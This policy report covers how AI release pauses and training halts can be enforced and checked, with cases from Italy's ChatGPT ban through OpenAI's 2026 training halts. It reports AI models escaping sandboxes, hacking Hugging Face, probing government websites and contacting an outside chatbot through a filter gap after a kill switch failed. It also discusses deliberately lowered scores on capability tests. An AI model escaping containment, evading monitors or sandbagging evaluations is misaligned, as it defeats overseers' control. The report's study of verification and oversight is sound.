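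Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. For two working days, Italian programmers who listed an employer were about half as likely as usual to publish a new version of their software. The difference then disappeared. They suggest that people lost time looking for ways around the ban, but the evidence for any loss of output is weak. Other measures of these programmers' activity showed no significant change, and neither did the activity of programmers without a listed employer.

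*Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian searches for "VPN", a common bypass tool, fell back to normal once the ban ended. These searches came from all internet users, so they don't show how many people kept using ChatGPT. A worldwide halt would be harder to get around because the service wouldn't work in any country.

The legal dispute lasted much longer than the ban. In late 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard the case in March 2026 and annulled the fine on a point of jurisdiction. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

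### Bans on DeepSeek's app

A foreign company that doesn't cooperate is harder to stop. When the Garante questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply entirely unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante, 2025).

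The DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores the day before the order to block it, but the web version still worked (Opanasenko, *Italy blocks Chinese chatbot DeepSeek*). The order was definitive, unlike the temporary one against ChatGPT (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*). Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025) lists the block as still in force.

South Korea's privacy regulator instead recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek accepted, according to AFP's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025). The app left the country's stores on 15 February 2025, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The website also stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*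 (2025) reported that downloads resumed on 28 April.

Some governments restricted only their own use of DeepSeek. Australia banned it from government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers. These bans are easy to enforce because the government owns the machines, but they don't restrict public use.

Removing an app from stores mainly stops new users from installing it. The model itself remains available, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights. Another company could host R1 on its own servers and sell access without sending any data to China, which would address the regulators' main concern about privacy. A government that wanted to stop people from using the model would have to act against all of those hosts too.

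### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could exploit such flaws, so Anthropic offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that could use it to repair their software. On 2 June, according to TechTarget, it extended access to roughly 150 more organisations.

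Anthropic meant to keep models this capable from the public only temporarily, while it built safeguards, and it expected that others would soon have similar abilities. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and that only selected customers can use Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes sensitive questions about cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The safeguards also restrict questions about dangerous biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

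The restriction gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic kept improving its models. By the time it lifted the restriction, the company had built Mythos 5, an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

Three days after the release, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos or Fable models. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time. It therefore cut off every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

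The department later allowed release to some trusted partners. It withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Any customer could confirm the shutdown by trying to use Fable 5, so nobody needed to inspect a data centre.

### Powers under European law

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also demand access to the model to evaluate it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

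The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. A company could therefore keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could stop a release but not the work leading up to it.

National privacy regulators can act too, as the Garante did, and their powers don't depend on how capable a model is. But they can step in only where a company mishandles personal data, so they would have no grounds for an order against a dangerous model if the company handled personal data properly.

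### Powers under American law

No US federal law gives officials a general power to block a model because it is unsafe. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which models the test should cover. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

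According to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, companies that refuse to take part face no penalty but may still feel pressure to cooperate, because the government is an important customer for many AI systems.

Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used export law to take Fable 5 off the market. Cyber Security News reports that the letter to Anthropic relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

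Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the responsible bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

Export law is a poor basis for a safety pause because it regulates who receives a technology, not whether the technology is safe. Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 if it could have verified that all its users were American. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

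By October, the administration had a broader framework for AI models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. They can see that a company hasn't released a model, but they can't tell whether the government asked it to wait.

Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill from July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let federal officials block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts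 to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

The main state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to publish safety reports but not to get permission before a release. Florida has gone further by trying to bar OpenAI from developing, not just releasing, new models without independent safety guardrails.

### Internal use during a release pause

A company that stops releasing models can still use them internally to develop new ones, because it has the weights and the chips to run them. The better AI becomes at AI research, the more this internal use adds to capability growth.

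Anthropic and OpenAI already hold models far more powerful than those on sale, according to more than two dozen sources cited by the news site Axios on 24 November (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

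The report doesn't name these sources, and outsiders can't test the models they describe, but some results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Both companies can therefore get valuable research from models that nobody else can use.

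Unreleased models can also do harm. Mills reports that they caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Lau and colleagues, AI agents also broke into government websites and other outside systems during companies' tests. A ban on releases would not have prevented these incidents.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for its own use of models.

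California's SB 53 is one of the few rules that require companies to disclose information about their internal use of AI models. Large frontier developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The state can keep these summaries from the public. The law doesn't require companies to list their unreleased models or to report how much of their research those models do.

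European law is less clear. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the duty to notify could arise before release. But a recital to the Act indicates that a model doesn't count as on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that never planned to sell a model might argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

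The US export order did restrict some use of the models inside Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the licence requirement applied even to the company's foreign employees. American employees could still use both models, however, and the public had no way to check whether their foreign colleagues had lost access.

A pause on deployment could cover use by a company's own staff. Inspectors might read usage logs and interview employees. The recomputation checks developed for inference-only verification could also help, because they compare outputs with a list of permitted models, regardless of whether a customer or an employee wrote the prompt. If an unreleased model wasn't on the list, staff couldn't secretly run it on a large scale at a monitored site. But a few researchers need far fewer chips than millions of customers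 do, so a company could run the model at a small site that inspectors didn't know about.

Developers would also need an exception for safety tests, since they can't test a model without running it. An allowance of one billion tokens would cover 100,000 test tasks of 10,000 tokens each. It would also cover as many research tasks of that length, so inspectors would still have to check what staff asked the model to do.

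### Weights that people have already downloaded

When a company shuts down a hosted model, its customers lose access because they never had the weights. After a company publishes weights, each person who downloads them has a complete copy that works without the company's servers. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, the time to download it over a connection of one gigabit a second is:

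671 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 5,400 seconds, or an hour and a half

If a regulator had ordered DeepSeek to remove the file the next morning, other people would already have had copies. The Commission's power to request a recall has the same limit, because a developer can delete its own copy but doesn't know who has the others.

Governments could still make a published model harder to use. R1's weights need more memory than eight H100s have, so few people can run the full model at home. A government could order cloud companies not to host the model and websites not to distribute it. That would reduce casual use, but it would not stop a foreign company or anyone with a suitable server. Smaller or compressed versions also need much less hardware.

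A pause on publication has to begin before the weights are public. A company could sell access to a hosted model for several months, fix the problems that users found, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. Such a pause would be easy to monitor, because outsiders can see when weights are published. Preventing theft is harder, since a single employee or hacker could steal the weights and publish them.

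### The effect on capability growth

Halting releases would reduce misuse by outsiders, especially where a new model can do something dangerous that older ones can't. The Mythos restriction shows how this can work, though the benefit lasts only until someone else releases a similar model, probably within months. Withholding a model also makes it harder for competitors to copy its abilities through distillation.

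The effect on the company's own progress is much smaller, and a halt could even speed it up. If a company used half its chips to serve customers and half for research, a halt covering all its models would let it double its research compute by moving the customer-serving chips to research. A halt covering only new models would free fewer chips, because customers would keep using the old models.

Supporters of a deployment pause can reply that customers' payments fund training. A company that can't sell its models will eventually struggle to buy chips. Take OpenAI's compute commitment of about $50 billion for 2026, and suppose that revenue paid for half of it and that a halt cut revenue by 40%:

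$50 billion × 0.5 × 0.4 = $10 billion, or 20% of the compute budget

If the company's compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of AI computing power do, a 20% cut would set it back by about three months, far less than a halt to training would. New investment could make up for some of the lost revenue, especially if investors expected the deployment halt to be short.

An indefinite halt would be more serious, because investors fund AI companies in the hope of future sales. But a company could earn money without releasing its best model. Anthropic charged selected customers for Mythos Preview after their free credits ran out, and Mills reports that companies could sell specialised products for science or business while keeping the underlying model to themselves. A deployment pause would have to cover those sales to put much pressure on training budgets. Even then, it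 would put almost no pressure on a government-funded project.

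## Can a company's own pause or slowdown be checked?

Anyone can see that a company has withheld a model from sale. A halt to training is harder to see, because it happens inside the company's data centres, where the chips may keep running other work. OpenAI announced two such halts in 2026 and described them in more detail than any other developer has.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026

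In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox, an isolated software environment, and hacked into parts of Hugging Face. The models were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the sandbox to contain them, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. Under the company's safety rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

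OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company responded to the hack. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

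OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither statement mentions a halt to pre-training.

Three weeks after the restart, on 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in a sandbox's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The Beijing News (2026), citing Chinese state television, reported that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the training job only after two and a half hours. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause a job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill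 switch had failed.

OpenAI announced its second halt just after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. News reports therefore linked the two, but OpenAI's incident report gave the escape on 20 September as the reason for the halt. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

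| | First halt | Hold on the largest run | Second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's hacking ability | The same | The escape on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | One large reinforcement learning run | Training, testing and tool-using inference with the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, with no start date given | Until 28 August | About six days, until 1 October |
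| What continued | Research jobs that met the new security rules | Smaller training runs and tests | Work with less capable models |
| What ended it | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring | New safety and security requirements | Tighter controls, and no internet access during frontier training |

### What outsiders could confirm

The public learned of the first halt only after it was over. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two-week halt had begun. The Associated Press later dated it to July. It is also unclear whether the largest run had begun before OpenAI held it back, because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. If the run had not yet begun, holding it back would have left no trace for an outsider to find.

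The end of the second halt was just as hard to see. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. For those 22 days, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought the halt was still in force.

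Satellite images would not have helped, because the chips could have stayed busy with other jobs. The workload checks researchers have proposed might have distinguished those jobs from the paused work, but nobody has installed them at OpenAI's sites.

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release. The official's statement confirms that OpenAI told the government about this part of its slowdown, but not that anyone checked its training.

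In October, the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI's own AI agents had also searched for ways out of the training environment and found flaws in nearly all the services that still had some connection to the internet. These tests help show whether training was safe to resume, but they don't show whether it had stopped. OpenAI restarted training three weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings.

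There are still reasons to believe the halts took place. OpenAI disclosed embarrassing failures along with them, and many employees would have known if the company had invented a pause. It also reported that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is harder to judge how much the halts slowed OpenAI's progress. Beam's whole reinforcement learning run took about four weeks, so two weeks is a real delay to a run of that kind. But OpenAI did not publish how it used the freed chips in the meantime, and it could have used them for other research.

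Outsiders know even less about Anthropic's pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training. The company had once committed to pausing if its models became too capable to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Outsiders can compare a company's behaviour with a written commitment, but when a company pauses at its own discretion, it can also choose what counts as a pause.

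### Publishing how a company uses its compute

A company can make its slowdown checkable by publishing how it uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job, sort the jobs into capability work and other work, publish each category's share of compute, and have an outside auditor check the figures.

The log would record the chip-hours each job used, who started it, when it ran and on what type of chip. For research jobs, it would also include the code and datasets. For inference, it would include the model, the number of tokens and usually the conversation itself, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data. Each entry would also show whether the job's outputs were used in training. Links between entries would let an auditor trace a training run back to the AI agent that launched it.

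The company would then convert all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Capability work would include experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability work. This overlap would be easier to handle than under a ban, because a developer could still run a mixed job, like the last round of R1's training, by using part of its capability allowance.

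Dean and Larsen give an example of a company before and during a slowdown:

| Use of compute | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, including safeguards, other research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The 66% includes two percentage points for serving customers whose conversations the company later uses in training. Most of the freed chips would serve customers, so the company could earn money from them during the slowdown. That makes the plan much cheaper than switching data centres off, and more attractive to investors than a halt to deployment.

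But a share says nothing about the total. If the company's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of AI computing power do, its capability research would be back at the original amount of compute after:

ln(66 ÷ 20) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 16 months

To keep the slowdown going, the company would have to lower the share further or stop adding chips. Better algorithms would shorten the 16 months, since each chip-hour of research would achieve more.

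Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures every two weeks, for example, with an account of the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. A report like this would have revealed OpenAI's restart on 1 October within weeks, even without an announcement. Short halts could still be hard to recognise. If a company that normally spent 66% of its compute on capability research stopped all of it for six days in a fortnight, the average would be:

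66% × 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 38%

OpenAI stopped only some of its work in September, so the fall would have been smaller.

Each report would also describe a random sample of projects that the company had classed as other work, perhaps 30 of them. Larger projects would be more likely to appear, because the sample would be in proportion to compute. If a tenth of this compute really went to capability research, the chance that the sample included at least one such project would be:

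1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96%

If only one in 50 did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the problem from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to make their figures look better. They worry most about research on compute outside the company's records, and about capability work that a company labels as something else. Neither requires an outright lie; for example, a manager whose budget depends on how a project is classified has a reason to describe it as safety research. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could hide work from the executives.

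Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even when a company has strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%, and would have cut that research by 61% instead of 70%. That is accurate enough to show that a company has slowed down a lot, but far too loose for a ban on training runs above a low threshold. At a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days.

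Penalties for false figures matter as much as the audit. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them into financial reports or a dedicated law with heavier penalties. They expect executives who could be held liable to check their own companies more carefully. Their 6% figure is an estimate, and no company has tried the system yet.

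### Limits based on perplexity

A company can become more capable without using more compute, so OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limiting ability instead. On 30 November 2026, they called for AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

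Their suggested yardstick comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage the model has not seen and notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of n tokens:

perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the n probabilities)^(1/n)

Suppose a model reads "The kettle began to" and the next three tokens are "boil", "and" and "whistle". If the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit would set a minimum, and a company would need permission to train a model that scored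 below it.

A perplexity limit has some advantages over a compute threshold. If researchers find a more efficient way to pre-train, the new model's perplexity falls and the limit still applies, so nobody has to lower a FLOP figure. Developers can measure perplexity during a training run and stop before they reach the limit. An auditor could test the model on a secret passage using only the model's probabilities, without access to its weights or code.

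Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's results support the first and last of these objections. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from reinforcement learning, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would not have detected any of them. If companies could not pre-train a better base model, they would have a strong incentive to use their chips for reinforcement learning instead. Measuring the finished model's perplexity wouldn't solve this, because reinforcement learning trains a model to complete tasks, which doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting ordinary text.

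Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, which has nothing to do with ability. In the example, a perplexity of 4 came from a total probability of 1/64 spread over three tokens. If another model gave the same text the same total probability but divided it into six shorter tokens, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. Testers can correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens. It is harder to make sure that a company has submitted its best model and that the model is performing as well as it can. Most benchmarks reward high scores, but a company near this limit would want its model to seem less capable than it is, and deliberately lowering a score takes no skill.

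Kaplan's objections don't rule out other kinds of capability limits. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, research or long software tasks, which do reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. These tests also have gaps, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. A set of measures would be harder to game than a single number, but competitors would also have more trouble agreeing on it.

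### Inspectors inside the company

Audits and capability tests depend on what a company hands over. In AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose stationing inspectors permanently inside the companies, which they call whole-lab inspection. They designed it for a deal between the United States and China, but a domestic regulator could use it too.

Besides training records, the inspectors could read internal messages and code, and walk through offices and data centres. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Inspectors could use AI agents to search all this material.

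Chip monitoring might show that 10,000 chips were generating text, but an inspector could find out whether the text was for customers or for a reinforcement learning run, who had ordered the run and what the model was supposed to learn. During OpenAI's first halt, an inspector could have checked when each model was last saved and asked the researchers what they had worked on since. The inspector would also have seen the October restart on the day it happened.

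Inspectors could also enforce rules that leave no physical trace. Choussat and Khoja suggest limiting how long AI agents may work unsupervised and banning them from starting training runs. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether these were capability research. This would make it much harder to mislabel projects in a compute disclosure, because inspectors could read what the team had written about a project before anyone classified it.

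The main objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that rival states can already steal these secrets, so a country that refused inspections and raced ahead would probably lose them anyway.

This reply understates how much more inspectors could learn than spies. An inspector could legally study current work every day and ask the researchers to explain it, while a spy gets fragments, may misunderstand them and risks arrest. Chinese companies are behind American ones, so Chinese inspectors would have more to learn than American inspectors, and American companies would have more reason to refuse inspections.

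Secrecy is a smaller problem for a company's voluntary pause, because the inspectors don't have to come from a rival state. An American auditor could publicly confirm that OpenAI had stopped a training run, and wouldn't have to reveal how the run worked. The auditor would need protection from being fired for reporting bad news, and would have to be barred from joining a competitor soon afterwards. China would have little reason to trust this auditor, so domestic inspections could support a company's pause or an American law but not a treaty.

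Inspectors can also see only the places they are allowed to enter. To find chips that an American company had not declared, they could check chip makers' sales records, as Choussat and Khoja suggest.

### Antitrust law and the Paris Call

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, so the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a wider slowdown. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including those to hold back products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

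The companies had already disagreed about how much antitrust law hindered them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

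Altman and Brockman's proposal carries much more legal risk than OpenAI's halts, because competitors would agree on a ceiling for what they sell. OpenAI decided on its halts alone, and a company is generally free to make less of its own product. Verification could add to the risk if companies showed each other detailed records of their research and computing. They could reduce it by sending the records to an independent auditor who published only totals.

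A law that required every company to slow down would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. The US government has shown little interest in passing one. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, instead signed a joint declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

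The shared alerts could be useful, because both of OpenAI's halts followed incidents that other companies might want to guard against. But outside testers can't tell from a model's behaviour whether a company has stopped training its successor. The words "where appropriate" also let a company decide that a test isn't needed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even if every signatory paused, some of the world's largest developers could keep training.
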